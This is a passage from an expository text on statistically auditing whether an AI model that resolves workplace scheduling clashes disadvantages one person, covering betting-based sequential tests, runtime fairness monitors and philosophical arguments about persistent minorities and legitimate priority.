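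FJR+ can also detect neglect that EJR misses. In one of Teh's examples, five people make three decisions, and the fifth person never agrees with the others but gets their way every time. The other four split into two agreeing pairs in each round, and no pair agrees more than once. Each pair's claim under EJR is therefore ⌊1 × 2 ÷ 5⌋ = 0, so the record passes although four of the five people got nothing. Under FJR+, two of the four agree in each of the three rounds, which gives a total of 2 × 3 = 6. Since this is more than 5 × 1, at least one of the four should have had a favourable decision.

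### Envy over time

These standards suit decisions with one outcome for everyone, such as a meeting time. When an assistant hands out tasks, each person gets something different, and fair division offers another benchmark. A person *envies* a colleague if they would rather have had the colleague's share than their own. For burdens, person i's envy of person j is

Eᵢⱼ = (how bad i finds i's own tasks) − (how bad i would find j's tasks).

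Both terms use i's own ratings, so nobody has to decide whether Carla's dislike of support work is stronger than Ana's. If Carla finds all tasks equally unpleasant and has had 22 of them to Ana's 9, her envy of Ana is 13.

Some envy is unavoidable when tasks arrive one at a time. The main result, which Benadè, Kazachkov, Procaccia and Psomas proved in 2018, covers desirable items that people value between 0 and 1 and that must be given away as soon as they arrive. The largest envy among n people after T items can be kept to roughly √(T ÷ n), and no method can guarantee much slower growth. Total envy may keep rising, but envy per item shrinks towards zero. Drawing lots for each item achieves about the same rate.

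The same arithmetic applies when burdens are assigned by lot. If T equally unpleasant tasks go to n people at random, the difference between the number of tasks two particular people receive has a standard deviation of √(2T ÷ n). The table compares this with Carla's envy of Ana if the assistant keeps dividing tasks in the same proportions.

| Tasks | Typical gap from drawing lots | Carla's envy of Ana |
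|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 13 |
| 160 | 10 | 52 |
| 640 | 21 | 208 |

When the number of tasks quadruples, the gap due to luck doubles, while Carla's envy quadruples. An operator can therefore learn more from how fast the gap grows than from its size on any one day.

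## Statistical tests on a growing record of decisions

How a gap grows is most informative after hundreds of decisions, and Carla's team has made only 40. With a record this short, the operator has to estimate how often an even-handed assistant would produce a total like Carla's by chance.

### Could chance explain 22 losses?

Suppose the assistant draws lots for every clash, so that each colleague loses with probability 1/3. The number of Carla's losses, X, then follows a binomial distribution. Its mean is 40 × 1/3 = 13.3 and its standard deviation is √(40 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 3.0, so 22 losses are 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. If C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k clashes out of 40, the exact probability of 22 or more losses is

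P(X ≥ 22) = Σ C(40, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 22 to 40.

This comes to 0.39 percent, or one run in 257.

That figure would be right if someone had singled out Carla before the first clash. A manager who looks at three totals and asks about the largest has had three chances to find something. Two people can't both lose 22 of 40 clashes, so the probability that somebody does is exactly three times as high, 1.2 percent. This is still well below 5 percent, the false-alarm rate that researchers conventionally accept. (It is the probability of such a record if the assistant draws lots, not the probability that the assistant draws lots.)

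### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

The calculation assumes the manager planned to look once, after clash 40. A manager who is worried about Carla will look earlier and more often, and every look is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the manager repeats the binomial test for Carla after every clash and acts as soon as the probability falls below 5 percent. If the assistant really draws lots, the chance of a false alarm is 13 percent within 20 clashes and 16 percent within 40. If the manager tests all three colleagues this way, the chance of at least one false alarm within 40 clashes is more than 40 percent.

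The chance of at least one false alarm keeps rising for as long as the checks continue. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that watches tosses of a fair coin and reports a 95 percent confidence interval after each one. Each interval has at least a 95 percent chance of being right, but the program is certain to report a wrong one eventually. The paper calls a program with this guarantee for each interval *pointwise sound*. A *uniformly sound* program meets the stricter standard of having at least a 95 percent chance that all its intervals are right.

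One simple remedy is to halve the allowed false-alarm rate at each check, from 2.5 percent at the first to 1.25 percent at the second and so on, so that the rates never add up to more than 5 percent. But by the tenth check the limit is 0.005 percent, which only overwhelming evidence could meet.

### Testing by betting

A better remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets against the assistant. For Carla, it works like this:

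1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each clash, bet the whole stake that Carla's chance of losing is 1/2. The odds are those that would be fair if her chance were 1/3.
3. If she loses, multiply the stake by (1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. If she doesn't, multiply it by (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 0.75.
4. Carry the new stake over to the next clash.

If Carla's chance of losing really is 1/3, the average multiplier is 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. A large stake is therefore evidence that her chance is higher. After 22 losses and 18 favourable decisions, the stake is

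1.5²² × 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 42.

For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the stake has to reach 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Carla's stake of 42 would be enough if the manager had intended to watch only her. Splitting the same 5 percent among three colleagues raises the threshold to 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, which her stake does not reach.

The planned single test and the betting test therefore lead to different conclusions about the same record. A stake of 42 converts to a probability of 1 ÷ 42 = 2.4 percent for Carla alone and 7 percent for the three of them, compared with 1.2 percent for the single test. The betting test gives higher probabilities because it allows the record to be checked at any time.

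That freedom also means that once the stake has reached the limit, the alarm remains valid even if the stake later falls. If Carla got her way in the last two clashes, her stake was 75 after clash 38, and the manager could have raised the alarm then. If she lost both, her stake at that point was only 19.

### Why the bet allows repeated checking

The guarantee comes from a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let Mₜ be a quantity that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, and whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no larger than its present value. Ville's inequality states that

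P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, a fair game has at most a 5 percent chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20, however long it lasts. This is because no plan for when to stop, such as leaving as soon as the stake reaches 20, can raise the average result of a fair game above 1. If a gambler following that plan reached 20 in more than one game out of 20, the average would exceed 1.

Anytime-valid tests like this one correct for looking repeatedly, but not for looking in several places. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) draws the same distinction for physicists, who check many possible masses for signs of a new particle and may do so again as data arrive. In Carla's team, Ville's inequality accounts for the weekly checks, and the higher limit of 60 accounts for picking the worst-off of three people.

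### How many decisions a test needs

The bettor must choose the bet before seeing the outcome. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares this choice to the expected effect size that a statistician specifies when planning a trial. A bad choice can delay or prevent detection, but it doesn't cause extra false alarms.

The waiting time follows from the average growth of the stake's logarithm. If Carla's chance of losing really is 1/2, each clash adds on average

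1/2 × ln 1.5 + 1/2 × ln 0.75 = 0.059.

The stake reaches 60 when the total is ln 60 = 4.09, which takes about 4.09 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 70 clashes. At Carla's observed loss rate of 55 percent, it would take about 44 clashes. But if her true loss rate is 40 percent, the stake shrinks on average, even though she loses more than a third of the time. A bettor who suspects a small bias has to bet more cautiously and wait much longer.

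| True loss rate | Chance that one planned test after 40 clashes detects it | Best multipliers (loss, no loss) | Average clashes until the stake reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2% | 1.08, 0.96 | 2,600 |
| 40% | 7% | 1.2, 0.9 | 420 |
| 50% | 44% | 1.5, 0.75 | 70 |
| 55% | 68% | 1.65, 0.675 | 42 |
| 67% | 98% | 2, 0.5 | 18 |

The second column gives the *power* of the single test, corrected for three colleagues. The test flags a bias only if there are at least 21 losses in 40 clashes. Even at a true loss rate of 50 percent, it misses the bias more than half the time, so finding no bias after 40 clashes is weak evidence that none exists.

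Very short records can't trigger an alarm. The chance that the same one of three people loses the first three clashes is 3 × (1/3)³, or 11 percent, so an unbroken losing streak isn't significant at the 5 percent level until the fourth clash, when the chance falls to 3.7 percent. A betting test with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.75 needs 11 losses in a row to reach its alarm threshold of 60. Some conflicts, such as who works over Christmas, come up only once a year, so Carla could lose that one every year for a decade without triggering an alarm.

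### Betting tests on deployed models

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built a test of this kind for models that make predictions about two groups of people. If Y⁰ and Y¹ are the model's outputs for the next person from each group, between 0 and 1, the stake changes by the factor

1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹).

The number λ sets the size and direction of the bet. It starts at zero, and an algorithm adjusts it between −1/2 and 1/2 using the results so far, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the bias. While the two groups get similar results, the bets stay small and the auditor loses little of the stake.

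The researchers tried the test on records of credit defaults, American census data and health insurance data, using models that treated the groups unequally. They compared it with the permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large gap. When repeated on each new batch of data without a correction, the permutation test sometimes found the bias sooner than the betting test, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50 percent. Halving the permitted rate for each batch reduced false alarms but made the permutation test slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate.

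For a gap Δ between the groups' average outputs, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected waiting time grows no faster than

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)),

apart from a constant factor. Halving the gap therefore makes the wait slightly more than four times as long. The gap was about 0.03 in the credit data and 0.06 in the insurance data, so the credit model should take a good deal longer to catch.

An auditor may want to ignore gaps smaller than some tolerance ε. To do this, the test splits the stake between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from the difference in each. The test takes longer when the true gap is closer to ε.

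The researchers also extend the method to more than two groups. It compares each group with the next one on the list, so three colleagues need two comparisons and a limit of 40 instead of 60. This doesn't help Carla, because comparing her with Ben leaves out the nine clashes that Ana lost. With Carla's 22 losses against Ben's 9, even the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, reaches a stake of only about 17.

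If the record ends before the stake reaches its limit, the auditor can draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and raise the alarm if the stake is at least U times the limit. With a stake of 42 and a limit of 60, Carla would have a 70 percent chance of an alarm. The mathematics is sound, but it would be hard to explain to the team that the finding depended on a random draw.

### Watching many people at once

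An operator with a hundred teams like Carla's has 300 people to watch. Sharing a 5 percent false-alarm rate among all of them raises the limit from 60 to 6,000 (300 ÷ 0.05). A growing stake gets from the old limit to the new one quickly, so for someone whose true loss rate is 50 percent, the average wait only roughly doubles, from about 70 clashes to 148.

Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate like this is called a Bonferroni correction. It looks at the largest single stake and ignores the others, which wastes evidence if many people are losing unfairly at the same time. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare it with three ways of combining stakes from many streams of data:

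| Test | Raises the alarm when | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The largest stake reaches k/α, for k streams | Few streams have a problem |
| Average | The average stake reaches 1/α | Few streams have a problem |
| Product | All the stakes multiplied together reach 1/α | Many streams have a problem |
| Balanced | Half the average plus half the product reaches 1/α | Either |

They simulated 250 streams a thousand times, with a false-alarm limit of 1 percent. When only a few streams had a problem, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, and the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. The product test multiplies the stakes from all the streams, and the healthy streams' stakes tend to shrink, which offsets the growth in the affected ones. With 30 percent of the streams affected, all four tests took about equally long, typically between 140 and 200 steps.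 With 75 percent affected, the product test usually needed fewer than 50 steps. The balanced test was close to the fastest in each case.

They then audited ConceptCLIP, a model that diagnoses medical images, on ten combinations of imaging method and body part. Its predictions were noticeably biased on eight of the ten, and the product and balanced tests detected this first. When they corrected the predictions for every combination except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

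The product of the three stakes is unsuitable within a team like Carla's. Each clash has exactly one loser, so it multiplies one stake by 1.5 and the other two by 0.75, and the product falls by 16 percent whoever loses. Multiplying stakes makes more sense across separate teams, whose outcomes don't constrain one another. All four tests can only detect whether there is a problem somewhere, and the individual stakes then show where to look.

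### Pooling small teams

Many teams will never have enough clashes to be tested individually, but an operator can pool their records. Suppose each of 100 teams has had six clashes. If every assistant picked the loser at random, about 30 teams should contain someone who has lost at least four of the six. Finding 45 such teams would be more than three standard deviations above what chance would produce, which is strong evidence that something else is making certain people lose repeatedly.

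The pooled result doesn't identify the people affected. About 30 of the 45 teams could have reached the threshold by chance, and their records look the same as the others. The operator can investigate the shared software, but shouldn't tell any particular person that the assistant has been treating them unfairly.

Pooling can also erase the pattern. The average loss rate across all 300 people is exactly one third whatever the assistants do, because every clash has one loser out of three. To find anything, the operator has to sort people by something that might explain the losses. If the assistant breaks ties alphabetically, the people who come last in their teams' lists might lose 252 of the 600 clashes instead of the expected 200, an excess of 4.5 standard deviations. But like a comparison of men and women, this test misses persistent losers who are spread evenly over the alphabet. Counting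 lopsided teams can detect them because it picks up persistence of any kind, whereas pooling by list position detects only a common cause. The operator still needs the individual records with either method.

### Monitors that estimate the loss rate

The manager can use a betting test to decide when to raise an alarm. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a deployed system and updates its result after every decision, can also estimate how large the bias is. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, explain these monitors with coin tosses. In Carla's case, heads would be a loss and the coin's bias would be her underlying chance of losing. The monitor takes in the outcomes one by one and returns an interval for the quantity being estimated. Its designer has to specify in advance which quantity to estimate, how far into the future it should apply, what probability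 of error is acceptable, and what to assume about how the coin may change.

Counting is enough to show that Carla has lost 55 percent of her clashes. The manager needs statistics to estimate her underlying chance of losing or to predict future results. Without any assumptions, the long-run loss rate is impossible to estimate. Cano and colleagues imagine a process that produces only tails until some unknown moment and only heads afterward. However many tails a monitor has recorded, they don't show whether that moment will come.

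If the coin never changes, the monitor can report the observed rate plus or minus an error ε. For t observations and an error probability δ, they give the bounds

pointwise: ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t)

uniform: ε = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ t).

| Decisions | Error if the manager looks once | Error if the manager may look at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±21 percentage points | ±43 |
| 400 | ±7 | ±15 |
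| 4,000 | ±2 | ±5 |

With δ = 0.05, the pointwise interval for Carla's loss rate runs from 33.5 to 76.5 percent, which only just excludes one third. The uniform interval runs from 12 to 98 percent, which is too wide to be useful. At her loss rate, the uniform interval would need about 175 decisions to exclude one third. A bet that she loses more often than she should reaches its limit sooner because it tests only for losses above her share.

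### Systems with memory and hidden information

Successive decisions are often related. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* models such systems as Markov chains, in which the next event depends only on the present state. For a bank, the states might be an applicant's group, then the decision, then repayment. If the monitor can see every state, it can treat each visit to the same state as an independent trial. Computing time is no obstacle, since updating the verdict took between 13 and 54 microseconds in the paper's examples.

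An outside auditor usually sees less than this. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) considers a monitor that sees each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not, for example, their credit score. The visible events then no longer form a Markov chain, even if the hidden ones do. The paper's guarantee requires that the system's probabilities don't change, that it has settled into a stable pattern, and that it doesn't move in a fixed cycle. The auditor also has to know an upper limit on the system's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before its starting state has little effect on its current one.

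That last assumption can greatly increase the amount of data the monitor needs. In one lending example with 171 hidden states, the cautious estimate of the mixing time was about 170,000 steps, and the monitor would have needed about 4 billion observations to bring its error down to 0.1 for a simple comparison of two groups. In a smaller example, replacing the cautious limit of 205 steps with a sharper one of 7.5 made the intervals about five times narrower on the same data. An auditor who knows little about the system can therefore have a valid monitor that never produces a useful result.

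### Systems that change as they decide

If losing makes the next loss more likely, Carla's chance of losing changes throughout the record, so no single number describes it. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that can handle this if it is given the *change function*, which specifies how much each event shifts the average.

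Suppose each loss raises Carla's chance of losing the next clash by 5 percentage points, and each win lowers it by 5. Her first four clashes are loss, loss, win, loss, so the total shifts before each clash are 0, 5, 10 and 5 points. The monitor scores a loss as 100 and a win as 0, then subtracts the shift from each score to get 100, 95, −10 and 95. The average, 70 percent, estimates her chance of losing at the start. Adding back the 5-point shift gives an estimate of 75 percent for the fourth clash. Four observations are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks with more data just as it does for a coin whose odds stay the same.

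The researchers tested this on a simulated bank. A repaid loan raised the borrower's credit score by one point and a default lowered it by one, so each outcome moved the average score of a group with N members by 1/N. Each update took about 3 microseconds, and the monitor's intervals followed the true gap between the groups. The monitor also showed that a bank seeking only profit became fairer over time than one that enforced equal opportunity in each round, as earlier simulations had found.

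The bank's change function is the rule for updating credit scores, but an office has no such rule. Nobody knows how much one Friday repair raises Carla's chance of getting the next one, or how many objections she will drop after losing three times. The method's guarantees are also only pointwise, so a manager who uses it repeatedly faces the false-alarm problem again.

### What breaks the tests

**Dependent decisions.** Suppose the assistant makes one judgement about the week's workload, and that judgement settles four clashes at once. The 40 clashes then reflect only ten decisions. Even if the assistant draws lots for each decision, the standard deviation of Carla's total losses doubles to 6.0, so 22 losses are only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The betting test also fails. The stake is multiplied by 5.1 if Carla loses all four clashes and by 0.32 if she loses none, so the average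 multiplier for each group of four is 1.9 instead of 1. The stake therefore grows on average even though nobody is at a disadvantage in the long run.

Cano and colleagues give a similar example in which a process tosses one of two coins and only rarely switches between them. One coin shows heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Heads and tails balance out eventually, but a monitor that assumes independent tosses will report a bias with high confidence long before then. The manager can reduce this problem by placing one bet for each separate judgement, which requires a log of which clashes the assistant settled together.

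**Unequal stakes.** Weighting clashes by importance makes the record less informative than its length suggests. If 36 clashes have weight 1 and four have weight 5, the weighted total is about as variable, relative to its size, as the total from 23 equal clashes. A person could also lose 13 of the 40, about their fair share, but lose all four important ones. A test of the plain count would miss this pattern. Under a fair draw, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 81 for a particular person and 1 in 27 for any of the three. Betting tests can use weighted losses as long as the scores have a fixed maximum and the team sets the weights before the outcome is known. If the manager chooses the weights after seeing who lost, the test's guarantee no longer holds.

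After a model update, past fair behaviour can hide new unfair behaviour. Suppose Carla loses 33 of the first 99 clashes, and then an update raises her chance of losing to 55 percent. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.75, her stake has fallen to 0.004 by the time of the update. It then needs about 104 more clashes to reach 60, instead of the 44 it would need from a fresh start. The adaptive bets of Chugg and colleagues are less affected by past fairness. When they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, their test took longer but still detected the bias and kept to its false-alarm limit. The permutation test exceeded its limit in a notable share of cases, even with the correction. The test by Chugg and colleagues may still miss a bias that appears and then goes away.

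If the operator knows the date of the update, the simplest solution is to start a new stake that day and reserve part of the permitted false-alarm rate for it. If the provider changes the model without notice, the operator can start a small new stake at every decision and monitor their sum. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts to monitor a lender's risk model, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes e-detectors, which adapt betting tests to detect when a change occurs. Restarting endlessly gives a weaker guarantee, since false alarms are rare on average but one is bound to occur over a long enough period.

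All the calculations for Carla assume that her fair share of the losses is one third, and they can mislead if that assumption is wrong. If a legitimate priority made her fair share 45 percent, a bet on 55 percent would have produced a stake of only 2.2 from her record, too little to count as evidence. Where such priorities apply to individual decisions, the test has to account for them case by case. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) does this by testing whether an outcome still depends on a person's group once other factors are held constant.

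## Telling unfair treatment from legitimate priority

An auditor can test a proposed justification for Carla's losses by predicting how many clashes, and which ones, she would have lost if it were the real reason, then comparing that prediction with her actual losses.

### Reasons that could justify an unequal record

Someone with authority may have ranked the colleagues' wishes. An employer can put client work before internal meetings, much as a trust deed can entitle one beneficiary to more than another, although trustees must otherwise treat them impartially. The auditor has to find the instruction, check that it was given before the decisions, and count the clashes it covers. A rule about client work, for example, doesn't cover always having Carla take the minutes.

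Ana and Ben may also have had more at stake than Carla. Saunders (2010) gives the example in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* of a decision that affects women more than men, where justice may require giving women more influence. To test this explanation, the auditor can rank the stakes in every clash before looking at who lost. If Carla had the least at stake in 22 clashes and lost exactly those, the explanation holds. If she had the least at stake in only 12, it accounts for at most 12 losses.

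People disagree about how much a greater stake justifies. An assistant that maximises total benefit decides against the person with the smallest stake every time, however small the difference. Saunders cites the philosopher John Broome's rival view that fairness means satisfying competing claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose Ana's and Ben's claims are worth 10 points each and Carla's are worth 9. The 40 clashes produce 80 favourable decisions, so Carla's proportional share is 80 × 9 ÷ 29, or about 25, which leaves her with about 15 losses. On Broome's view, a claim that is 10 percent weaker is far from enough to justify 22 losses.

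If Carla agreed to take the awkward slots in exchange for Fridays off, the auditor should check that she knew roughly how many slots to expect and that she actually got the Fridays. Her silence is poor evidence of consent, because people who keep losing may stop objecting. Hypothetical consent is even weaker. DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably* discusses the argument that rational people who didn't yet know their place in society would accept rules that leave some of them with uncompensated harm, because each would expect to gain overall. Carla might well have accepted the assistant on those terms in January, but by clash 40 she knows that she is the one of the three colleagues who keeps losing.

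Finally, the assistant may have judged each clash on its merits, and Carla may have had the weaker case more often. This explanation requires that Ben would lose on the same facts. It also requires that the facts don't result from earlier losses, but Carla is the fastest at repairs partly because the assistant kept giving them to her.

### The argument that losses even out

Another defence concedes that nobody compensates the loser of a particular clash, but holds that everyone gains over a long run of decisions. Economists made this argument about public policy in the 1930s and 1940s. They wanted a way to approve reforms that hurt someone, because few reforms are Pareto improvements, which help at least one person and harm nobody. Under the easier Kaldor–Hicks test, named after two economists who wrote about it in 1939, a reform is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the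 losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually compensate them.

This gave the losers nothing, so some economists appealed to the long run. John Hicks wrote in 1941 that if a community kept making such improvements, there was "a strong probability that almost all" of its members would eventually be better off. Cernea and Kanbur (2002), in *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement*, quote two more cautious versions. Harold Hotelling expected the law of averages to equalise the benefits of many improvements "to some extent, but never completely", and wanted compensation or relief for anyone who suffered serious hardship. Henderson wrote in 1947 that the argument requires the changes to be numerous and the gains and losses to be "distributed at random among the population".

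To see why the condition matters, suppose each colleague gains one point by winning a clash and loses one point by losing it, compared with having no assistant. If the assistant draws lots, each colleague gains a third of a point per clash on average. The table gives the chance that a particular colleague still loses more clashes than they win.

| Clashes | A fresh draw each time | One draw that settles every clash |
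|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 8% | 33% |
| 40 | 1% | 33% |

When an independent draw settles each clash, a longer series makes it less likely that anyone loses out overall. When one draw decides the whole series, the same person loses every clash, and more decisions don't help. A persistent bias does more harm as the series gets longer, since someone who loses 55 percent of clashes is 4 points behind after 40 clashes and, on average, 40 points behind after 400. In the actual record, the team has gained 40 points overall. Ana and Ben have each gained 22, and Carla has lost 4.

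The argument is therefore no excuse for Carla's record. It implies that losses will spread out, and her 22 losses are evidence that they haven't. Anyone who still expects her results to improve should be able to say what will change.

In *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*, Xu and Yoshihara (2019) prove that competitive markets can leave some people worse off than they were at the start, even in an economy where technology keeps improving and nobody's initial resources ever shrink. Growth changes prices, and a person whose goods fall in price can end up poorer despite owning more of them. The result extends to every efficient allocation method that never leaves anyone worse off than if they had kept their own resources. An assistant that settles each clash efficiently can't assume that Carla will be better off in the long run either.

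The losses also have to be small. DeMartino notes that the long-run defence assumes no loss is bad enough to "bankrupt" a person and end their part in the game. It also assumes that later gains can repair every harm, although some harms, such as losing the respect of one's community, may be beyond repair. For example, ten convenient meeting times might make up for ten early calls, but probably not for missing a parent's last Christmas.

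Kanbur points out that dams fail these conditions badly, because they are large and the people they displace are not a random sample of the population. Cernea reports that development projects in India displaced more than 20 million people between 1950 and 1980, and that 75 percent of them ended up worse off. Kanbur recommends compensating the losers of each project and adding a general safety net for anyone the compensation misses.

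### Persistent minorities and taking turns

Democratic theorists call a group in Carla's position a *persistent minority*, which loses every vote because the same majority always votes together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from majority tyranny, since the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, though the two sides never agree on what that would mean. Saunders observes that members of such a minority may sometimes get what they want, but only when the majority wants it too.

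Majority rule is easiest to defend when majorities shift, so that people who lose one vote can reasonably hope to win the next. Members of a permanent minority know the result in advance. Saunders compares asking them to accept majority rule to proposing to settle a disagreement with a biased coin.

Thomas Christiano argues that people should obey democratic decisions because an equal say publicly treats them as equals. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he explains that the same principle limits what a democracy may do. If a group is a persistent minority and never gets its way, everyone can see that the system sets back its basic interests, and the system no longer treats its members as equals. The majority then loses authority, at least over them. By this reasoning, "Ana and Ben both preferred 8:30" is a good reason in clash 3 of Carla's team but becomes a weaker one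 each time the assistant uses it.

The law professor Lani Guinier made a similar point about race in American legislatures. As Lewyn recounts in a review of her 1994 book, Guinier argued that racial minorities could win a proportional number of seats and still be poorly represented, because white legislators might consistently outvote the legislators minorities elected. Her ideal was a majority whose membership changes, so that different groups take turns at winning. She also suggested giving minorities a veto in some circumstances. President Clinton nominated her to head the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in 1993 but withdrew the nomination after a dispute over these ideas.

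But strictly taking turns can be unfair to the larger group. Saunders imagines a society in which three quarters of the people care only about material wealth and one quarter would pay for clean streets and trees. If the two groups disagree on four decisions, it seems unfair for the larger group to win all four. Taking turns would give the smaller group two, which also seems too many for a quarter of the population. A proportional split would give the larger group three and the smaller group one.

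*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Each of N people controls 1/N of the decisions and can assign that share only to their own favourite option. The score is the portion of these shares that the actual decisions fulfil. Suppose Ana and Ben always want one option, Carla always wants another, and the assistant alternates between the two. Ana and Ben control two thirds of the decisions but get their option only half the time, while Carla's third is completely fulfilled, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

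The score can also detect a disadvantage that doesn't show up in average satisfaction. In an example from the same paper, two children both rank the seats in a car as front, back right, back left. One always sits at the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. If the seats are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, both children average 2, but the first never gets the front seat. Caiata and colleagues don't think a good second choice makes up for an unequal say. An office might reasonably disagree if Carla would rather have a tolerable slot every week than a perfect one every third week.

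Protecting a minority can go too far. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality when there are persistent minorities, and defends institutions that limit majority rule, such as federalism. *When Should the Majority Rule?* warns that such limits can also protect powerful minorities and distort political competition, and recommends keeping them to a minimum. For example, if Carla could veto every early meeting, she would have more power than Ana and Ben together.

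### How far back a record should count

Whether losses have evened out depends on the period under review. Philosophers who value equality disagree about whether it should hold between whole lives or between periods within them. Dennis McKerlie and Larry Temkin both examined this question. *Equality of when?*, by Galanis and Veneziani, analyses three answers: equality between complete lives, between corresponding segments of lives, and between simultaneous segments.

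Suppose every newcomer to a team takes the awkward slots for a year. Ben loses 22 clashes in his first year and 9 in his second, then leaves. Carla joins one year after Ben and has the same two results. If we treat their whole time on the team as a "life", the three views compare them as follows:

| View | What it compares | Ben | Carla | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lives | Their whole time on the team | 31 | 31 | Equal |
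| Corresponding segments | First year with first year | 22 | 22 | Equal |
| | Second year with second year | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| Simultaneous segments | The year they worked together | 9 | 22 | Unequal |

The main objection to the complete-lives view is that it allows large inequalities at every moment, as long as people eventually swap places. For example, a servant and a master who exchange roles halfway through life could have equally good lives. Kappel replies in *Equality, Priority, and Time* that taking this objection seriously should lead us to rethink why we care about equality, not to revise the complete-lives view.

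The simultaneous-segments view gives no reason to make up for past inequality. If Carla loses 13 more clashes than Ben one year and Ben loses 13 more than Carla the next, the two inequalities add up to 26 under this view instead of cancelling out. That seems wrong for meeting times, where colleagues commonly take turns. The view is more plausible for burdens that do their harm at the time, such as missing a child's bedtime for a year.

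An office can use both approaches. A total going back to when the colleagues began working together shows whether the burdens have evened out, and a quarterly limit keeps anyone from waiting too long. The total may have to include decisions made before the assistant arrived. If Carla had a free choice of slots for two years while Ben took the awkward ones, her 22 losses could fairly make up for that.

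### Comparing like with like

Once the auditor has decided which reasons are legitimate, a *stratified comparison* can show whether those reasons explain the record. For each reason, the auditor sorts the clashes by whether it applies, then compares Carla's losses in each group with the prediction for that group.

Suppose a written policy gives someone else priority over Carla in 20 of the 40 clashes, and no policy covers the other 20. In ten of the policy clashes, both colleagues come before her, so she has to lose. In the other ten, only one colleague comes before her and she ranks equally with the other, so she should lose about five. That makes 15 expected losses under the policy. Where there is no policy, she should lose a third of the 20 clashes, or 6.7. The last two columns show two ways her 22 losses might have been divided.

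| | Predicted losses | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clashes with a policy | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| 20 clashes without a policy | 6.7 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 21.7 | 22 | 22 |

The policy explains the excess in record A but not in record B, where Carla lost 15 of the 20 clashes in which nobody had priority over her. If the assistant had drawn lots for those 20, Carla would have lost at least 15 about once in 6,000 runs, and at least one of the three colleagues would have lost that many about once in 2,000. The assistant also broke the policy in Carla's favour at least three times, since she lost only seven of the ten clashes the policy required her to lose.

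Both totals are almost exactly what would be expected under the policy. An auditor who simply raised Carla's expected losses from 13 to 22 would clear both records.

Dividing the record leaves fewer clashes to test. With 20 clashes and a correction for three colleagues, the binomial test flags a bias only at 12 losses or more. If Carla's true chance of losing were 50 percent, the test would detect the bias only a quarter of the time, compared with 44 percent for all 40 clashes. Record A therefore gives no reason to suspect the assistant, but doesn't prove that it is even-handed.

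The auditor also can't adjust for every reason. Five yes-or-no factors, such as whether a client was involved or someone had already booked travel, divide the clashes into as many as 32 groups. With 40 clashes, most groups would contain only one or two. The auditor could then attribute almost every loss to its own combination of factors, and would have too few similar clashes to compare. The auditor should choose a few factors before seeing how they affect the result.

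### Adjusting for a factor that is itself unfair

Some factors predict losses very well because they are how the unfair treatment happens. Suppose the assistant always decides against whichever colleague words their request most mildly. Carla is the mildest 22 times, and Ana and Ben 9 times each, so Carla loses more often. If the auditor compares only requests with the same tone, this gap disappears, because all three lose whenever they are the mildest and never otherwise. Tone explains why Carla loses more often, but it doesn't justify deciding against her. She may also have become milder because objecting never worked.

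Seniority is a harder case, since many people accept it as a reason for priority. But if a small bias has held women back at one promotion after another, fewer of them will be senior. An assistant that defers to senior staff will then favour men, and a comparison between people of equal seniority won't show that pattern.

The auditor should therefore ask where a factor came from before adjusting for it. If the assistant's own decisions may have changed it, the auditor can use its value from before the first decision, such as how quickly each colleague repaired the invoicing tool in January. If an outside process may have distorted it, the auditor can report the result with and without the adjustment. For example, if Carla has nine excess losses before adjusting for seniority and one afterwards, whether the other eight are unfair depends on whether seniority is a fair reason, which the team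 and its employer have to decide.

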